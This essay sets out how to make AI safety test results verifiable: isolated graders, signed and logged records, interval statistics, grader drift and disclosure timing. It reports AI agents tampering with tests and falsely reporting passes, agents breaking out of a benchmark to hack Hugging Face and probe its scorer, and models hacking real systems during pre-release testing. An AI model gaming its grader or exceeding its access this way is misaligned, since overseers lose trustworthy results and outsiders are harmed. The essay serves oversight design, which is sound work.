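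*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, in which the evaluator has to run the agent's own program to find out whether it works. The running program can tamper with the tests around it or report that it passed. Moving the tests to a separate, clean environment isn't enough to prevent this. In an experiment the paper cites, the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of its attempts after such a move, because the program ran where the verdict was produced.

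Their system, SplitBench, published in November 2026, gives each part of the test only the access it needs:

1. The agent works in its own environment and hands in its program.
2. SplitBench copies the program into a fresh environment, which it assumes the program may take over completely.
3. A third component, the Oracle, keeps the expected answers. It sends over only the inputs, such as a piece of text to shorten, and receives the outputs.
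4. The Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the score.

A program that takes over the second environment can't fake a pass, because the right answers are never there. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two popular programming benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new and old scores matched on 98.7% of attempts, so the extra protection hardly changed the results for honest work.

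In a further test, hostile agents could read all the grading code, but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts. None of the attempts that succeeded did so because of a flaw in SplitBench. Most exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, which accepted programs that didn't really do the job. Keeping the grader separate from the agent protects the result from tampering, but it doesn't fix weak tests.

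The judge also has to handle its input safely. In one of the converted tasks, the Oracle reserved as much memory as the program's output specified, so a program could have crashed the machine by outputting a huge number. This problem would be harder for measurers of Assistant A. A harmful answer has no expected value to compare it with, so a person or another language model has to judge it, and the answer might contain text meant to influence a language model. A measurer could have people check a random sample of the grades.

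Impossible tasks can help expose cheating. Houlamy and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the tests contradict the instructions, so any agent that passes must have cheated. A measurer could mix a few such tasks into an ordinary test, but would need to do so carefully, because the impossible tasks in ExploitGym were a large part of why the agents broke out in July.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

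One could object that outside observers are a poor substitute for good internal records, because they see only the effects, late and incompletely. Hugging Face saw none of the warning signs in May and June, and on 16 July it still didn't know which model had attacked it. It also seems to have misjudged the agents' purpose. It concluded from its own evidence that they had come to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

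The criticism is right about causes but less convincing about speed, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. But Hugging Face was the victim and had a skilled security team, and nobody outside OpenAI could see the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Many outsiders are less well prepared than Hugging Face, and the effects on them could also be much harder to recognise than a break-in. For example, if Assistant A sent a false tip to a police website during a test, the police might dismiss it as spam.

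The police would have no way of knowing that an AI model had written the tip. The operator could find out from its own records, but only once it looked. Hugging Face noticed its incident first and the operator then explained it, but with the false tip, the operator would have to notice the problem and explain it. Legal reporting deadlines that start only when the company discovers an incident wouldn't shorten the delay before discovery.

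Internal records are therefore best for early warning and for explaining why something happened. They cover actions that never affect anyone outside, and they show which model was responsible. Only the operator can keep them, but it can send their hashes to an outside log as they are written, which would stop the operator and its agents from rewriting them later undetected.

Outside observers are better placed to report what the system did to other people and to measure how it behaves. They should sign their findings with keys that the system can't access. A measurer can test Assistant A for harmful answers without the operator's logs, and a bank or a website can report what an agent did there. If such a report matches nothing in the operator's records, either the records are incomplete or the report is mistaken, and someone has to find out which.

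The comparison should happen quickly. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact on 17 July but did not compare the stolen credentials until 20 July. If Hugging Face had published hashes of the credentials and account names its attacker had used, every AI company could have searched its own records for a match without learning anything it didn't already know. OpenAI might then have found its agents three days earlier, before they read the 956 secrets.

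## One status report worked through from measurement to reader

A reader can check almost nothing in the invented status line "Assistant A, version 7, harmful-answer rate 2.4%, measured today at 12:00 UTC". The record below adds what is missing. It is an illustration, not an existing standard, and all its names and values are made up.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant A, version 7, with a code digest covering its weights, filters, hidden instructions and settings |
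| Test | Harm Test 3.2, with hashes of the prompts, settings and grading rules, and the grader's name and version |
| Sample | 500 prompts, one answer each, none unanswered |
| Result | 12 harmful answers, or 2.4% (95% interval 1.4% to 4.1%) |
| Time | Ran from 11:05 to 11:50 UTC on 1 March 2027; expires at 12:00 on 2 March |
| Epoch marker | The public random number issued at 11:00 |
| Schedule | Test 60 of the 365 announced on 1 January |
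| Measurer | Harbour Laboratory, with its enrolment number and a link to its funding |
| Signature | Made with the laboratory's key for 1 March |
| Log position | Entry 48,213, with an inclusion proof and a countersigned checkpoint |

The signature covers every field above it. The log position comes after the signature because the log assigns a position only after receiving the signed record.

Harbour Laboratory sends its prompts to the public service from outside, and the servers that answer attest to the code digest. This assumes that the operator runs the public service on attested machines; otherwise, readers would have to trust the operator's claim about the digest. The number of unanswered prompts matters because an operator could hide harmful answers by letting those requests time out. With 12 harmful answers and 40 missing ones, the true number of harmful answers could be as high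 as 52 in 500, or 10.4%.

The report should describe the test as exactly as it describes the system. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to settle which questions to ask, how to format them, how to query the model and how to score the answers. The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, but this general advice still applies to them. Published results often omit these details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

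### The reader's checks

Software would normally make these checks, in this order:

1. Look for a record. If none arrives, the status is "unknown".
2. Check the signature against the public key in the register of measurers, and check that the key was valid on 1 March. If either check fails, the record is "not authentic" and the software ignores the rest.
3. Check that the measurer meets the reader's own rules on independence. If the operator had signed the record, the verdict would be "self-reported".
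4. Check the inclusion proof and the countersignatures on the checkpoint. A failure gives "unlogged".
5. Compare the expiry time with the clock, and search the later log entries for a newer result. The verdict may be "expired" or "superseded".
6. Ask the server for a new attestation and compare its code digest with the one in the record. A mismatch gives "different version".
7. Compare the schedule with the log. A gap gives "incomplete", with the number of missing results.
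8. Recalculate the rate and interval from the two counts, and check that the reader accepts this test. A failure gives "unsupported figure".

The signature check comes first because the later checks rely on fields that the signature protects, such as the expiry time, which a forger could otherwise set to any value. WhatsApp's app had a similar flaw because it took the patch level from the firmware's own report.

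If every check passes, the page can show that Harbour Laboratory found 12 harmful answers in 500 on 1 March and that the version it tested is still running. A green tick marked "safe" would imply far more than anyone had tested.

### What 500 prompts can show

Another 500 prompts would probably not produce exactly 12 harmful answers, even if nothing had changed. The usual formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of prompts. Here it gives 1.1% to 3.7%.

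Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no failures, *p* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the true rate were certainly zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is:

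```
p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
──────────────────────────────────────
              1 + z²/n
```

For 12 in 500 this gives the 1.4% to 4.1% in the record. The true rate could plausibly be almost twice the headline figure.

Even if 3,000 prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be above zero. If it were *r*, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be (1 − *r*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

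These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but the 500 prompts may cover only 50 topics, with ten wordings of each. An assistant that fails on one wording is more likely to fail on the others. If the correlation within a topic were 0.2, the 500 prompts would carry about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.0% to 5.8%. The record should therefore state how the prompts group together.

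Small differences between assistants deserve the same caution. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free program for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of many models. A third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Hourly tests and false alarms

Suppose the laboratory tests Assistant A every hour and raises an alarm whenever the result exceeds a threshold that an unchanged assistant would exceed only 5% of the time. The chance of no false alarms in 24 independent tests is 0.95^24, or about 29%. The page would therefore show at least one false alarm on about 71% of days when nothing had changed, and readers would soon ignore it.

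Checking after every answer causes similar trouble. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) repeated a standard 5% test after each new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing changed. In the runs with a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before it.

The laboratory could divide the 5% by 24 and use a limit of about 0.2% for each test. But it would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and evidence from one hour would not count towards the next. A sequential test lets evidence build up. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe such tests as bets against a claim. To test the claim that Assistant A's rate is at most 2.4%, with a rise to 6.1% in mind, the laboratory would do the following:

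1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each harmful answer, multiply the score by 0.061/0.024, or about 2.54.
3. After each harmless answer, multiply it by 0.939/0.976, or about 0.962.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05.

If the true rate is 2.4%, the average multiplier is 0.024 × 2.54 + 0.976 × 0.962 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the laboratory checks it or when it stops.

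Six harmful answers in the first 60 would raise the score to about 33 and trigger the alarm, while three would leave it below 2. If the rate were 6.1% from the start, the alarm would come after about 160 prompts on average. A later rise is harder to detect because the score falls while the rate of harmful answers is low. After 12 harmful answers in 500, the score would be about 0.0005. Zhou and colleagues also give versions for detecting a change partway through. More simply, the laboratory could restart the score each morning and raise the threshold to 1,000. False alarms would then occur on at most one day in 1,000, and detecting a rate of 6.1% would take about 350 prompts.

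The guarantee holds only if the tester draws prompts at random from the same pool, since a run of unusually hard ones would look like a change in the assistant. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the tester fixes the sample size or stopping time beforehand. A laboratory that wants to stop whenever it likes needs to publish a *confidence sequence* instead, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the laboratory checks the results.

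### When the grader changes

None of these intervals accounts for grading errors. If an automated grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers in a test of 500, it would add about five to the count, which is a large part of a count of 12. The international network advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

That comparison can go out of date. Many laboratories use another company's language model as the grader, and an update to the grader could raise Assistant A's score from 2.4% to 6.1% without any change in Assistant A. Li's remedy is to have the current grader regularly regrade some answers from a fixed set that people have already graded. Assistant A can't affect these old answers, so if their grades shift, the grader must have changed.

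Li tested this on a real change of grader, from one Gemini model to another, and the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. It was right in 110 of 120 runs after a change to stricter grading instructions. In the other ten, the changed grades could mislead the main monitor before the fixed set had provided enough evidence. The fixed set therefore has to appear often enough to provide that evidence first.

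### Freshness and expiry

A genuine record can still be an old one. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the text of RFC 9334, describes three ways to establish when somebody produced a statement:

- The signer can add a timestamp. This is convenient if the signer has a trustworthy clock, but many TEEs can only read a clock outside their protection.
- The reader can send a nonce for the signer to include. No clock is necessary, and Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, describe nonces as the common method today. But the signer has to answer each reader separately.
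- A distributor can send everyone the same epoch marker at regular intervals, and readers accept only statements with a recent one. One signature then serves any number of readers. An attacker who delays the markers can make an old statement look current, and one who can alter them can keep everybody in the same epoch indefinitely.

Epoch markers suit the test result because thousands of people may read it. The reader's software connects to the server anyway, so a nonce suits the attestation.

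The IETF document also warns that the values in a statement may be much older than the signature. Harbour Laboratory could count harmful answers on Monday and sign the count on Friday with Friday's marker. To prevent this, the random number issued at 11:00 also selects the 500 prompts, so the test cannot have started earlier. The pool must be much larger than 500 prompts, or the laboratory could test them all beforehand.

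Every claim also needs an expiry time, and the right period depends on the claim. An attestation might last ten minutes, because an operator can replace the running software in minutes, while a test result might last a day, because a careful safety test may take hours. Readers can set stricter limits. The system might still change just after signing, so a short expiry time limits how long a claim can be out of date but can't guarantee that it is current.

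### When no answer arrives

Web browsers faced the same problem when they checked whether a certificate authority had cancelled a certificate. The authority's server supplies a signed status statement, and IETF's *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* gives it fields for the time of the status and the time of the next update. Adam Langley, one of the inventors of Certificate Transparency, reported on his blog ImperialViolet (2014) that all browsers accepted the certificate if the server didn't respond. One reason was to keep one broken server from cutting people off from working websites.

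But an attacker who can intercept a connection can often block the status check too. ImperialViolet (2012) compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they worked except when people needed them.

An AI operator could benefit from silence in the same way. If its page kept showing 2.4% until a new result arrived, the operator would gain by delaying the 6.1% result. The page should therefore show "unknown" once a result expires and move the old figure to a dated history, so that readers don't mistake it for the current one.

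When the status is "unknown", a bank might still let Assistant A answer questions but stop it from making payments until a new result arrives. The laboratory can also avoid gaps by testing every 12 hours and treating each result as valid for 24, so that the page still shows a current result if one test fails to run.

### Results that never appear

Suppose an operator runs five tests of 500 prompts each and publishes the best. If the true rate of harmful answers is 2.4%, the best test will typically show about eight, or 1.6%, even if every answer and signature is genuine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a research team runs three studies and publishes only the one with positive results. Outsiders often have nothing to compare such a result with. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark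 pairs in their collection had results reported by only one party.

A schedule makes the omissions visible. On 1 January, Harbour Laboratory logs a plan for 365 daily tests, each with 500 prompts and a deadline for the result. It logs only hashes of the exact times so that the operator can't prepare. Every numbered test needs either a result or a signed notice explaining why there is none. If the log holds 58 results and one notice after the 60th deadline, one test is missing, and every reader can see which. Frequent notices would also be suspicious, particularly if they followed days with bad results.

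*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for auditing AI research agents. The auditor sets a total allowance for false positives in advance, and every audit that starts uses up part of it, even if nobody finishes it. Abandoning a bad run and trying again therefore leaves less of the allowance for later audits.

Plans sometimes have to change for good reasons. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) hashed the system, data, scoring program and hypotheses before each outside test, then ran the test once. It later disclosed that the scoring rule in its first test had been too lenient and stopped using that test's numbers as evidence. It also published a dated amendment to a later plan. A laboratory could do the same in a public log, which would confirm the dates. The schedule doesn't reveal private rehearsals by the operator, but it prevents the operator from choosing which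 of the laboratory's results people see.

### Why one test before release is not enough

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical result by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt designed to get past it, which NIST gave as a reason to keep testing AI systems after release.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument assumes a fixed policy, a fixed program that enforces it, and an attacker who uses the ordinary prompt interface. One version allows prompts of unlimited length. Another limits prompts to what a real model can read at once, but assumes far fewer rules than possible harmful prompts. The proof gives no method for finding a successful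 attack and no estimate of how common such attacks are.

The unprovable statements in the proof are about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing that length, and a filter that blocked everything would let no attack through. Vassilev therefore needs more argument to get from the theorem to the claim that every useful filter can be successfully attacked.

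The practical advice is sound anyway, because attackers keep finding new prompts. Vassilev cites experiments in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. Zhou and colleagues also argue, on statistical grounds, that passing a targeted audit is good evidence of general robustness only if the auditor would eventually have found any sizeable weak spot.

Version 7 can therefore become less safe without changing. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak on Tuesday, the code digest will still match on Wednesday, and the rate on ordinary prompts may still be 2.4%, but anyone who copies the jailbreak may get harmful answers. Test results should therefore expire even when the configuration stays the same, and the laboratory should add new attacks to its tests. It could publish one rate for a stable pool of prompts, to show the trend, and another for recent attacks.

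Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, frequently updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Each update changes the code digest, so the previous test result no longer applies. This could penalise careful operators, because their page would show "different version" after a repair, while a competitor that neglected repairs would keep its valid result. An extra test soon after each logged update would reduce that disadvantage.

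### What to publish at once

Attackers can also read a status page, and the IETF document notes that knowing a device runs weak firmware helps people aim attacks at it. Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it. A report about Assistant A could therefore endanger its competitors' users as well.

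The risk of publishing a status report depends on how detailed it is. An attacker learns little from an overall rate of 2.4%, which anyone with an account could estimate. A note that most of the harmful answers came from chemistry questions in Welsh would be much more useful to them, and they could use a notice that the content filter had failed at 14:10 to time an attack.

Delayed release gives the operator time to make repairs. The laboratory would log a hash of the full result at once and publish the result two weeks later. The hash would have to include a secret random number so that outsiders couldn't guess the count. The delay would also have to apply to good results, because otherwise a delay would reveal a bad one. But two weeks is too long for users. The GPT-4o episode lasted four days, so it would have ended ten days before users saw the result from its first day.

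Coarse grades can appear immediately. Suppose grade A covers rates up to 3%, and grade B covers rates above 3% and up to 10%. An attacker would learn little from either grade, but a reader wouldn't notice a rise from 3.1% to 9.9%. Chance can also change the grade. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 2.4%, about 15% of tests would give a result above 3%. The laboratory could avoid this by changing the grade only when a sequential test supports the change.

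Giving results only to regulators protects the details best, if the regulators can keep them secret, and lets the regulators order repairs. But the public would then have to trust the regulators' account instead of the operator's. A logged hash would at least let a court confirm later what the regulators received and when.

A mixture of these policies seems better than any one of them. The version, the time and the overall count could be public immediately, since attackers can estimate the rate themselves. The operator and the regulator would immediately receive the prompts and the breakdown by topic. The public would get the breakdown after the repair or by a fixed deadline, whichever came first. The prompts could stay secret from the public until the laboratory retired them.

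When a content filter fails, the operator stops confirming that it is on, and within minutes the page shows "unknown". This warns users without telling attackers whether the filter or the network has failed. The operator should also log a hash of the reason immediately and reveal the reason by a deadline, so that it can't use "unknown" to hide a failure indefinitely.
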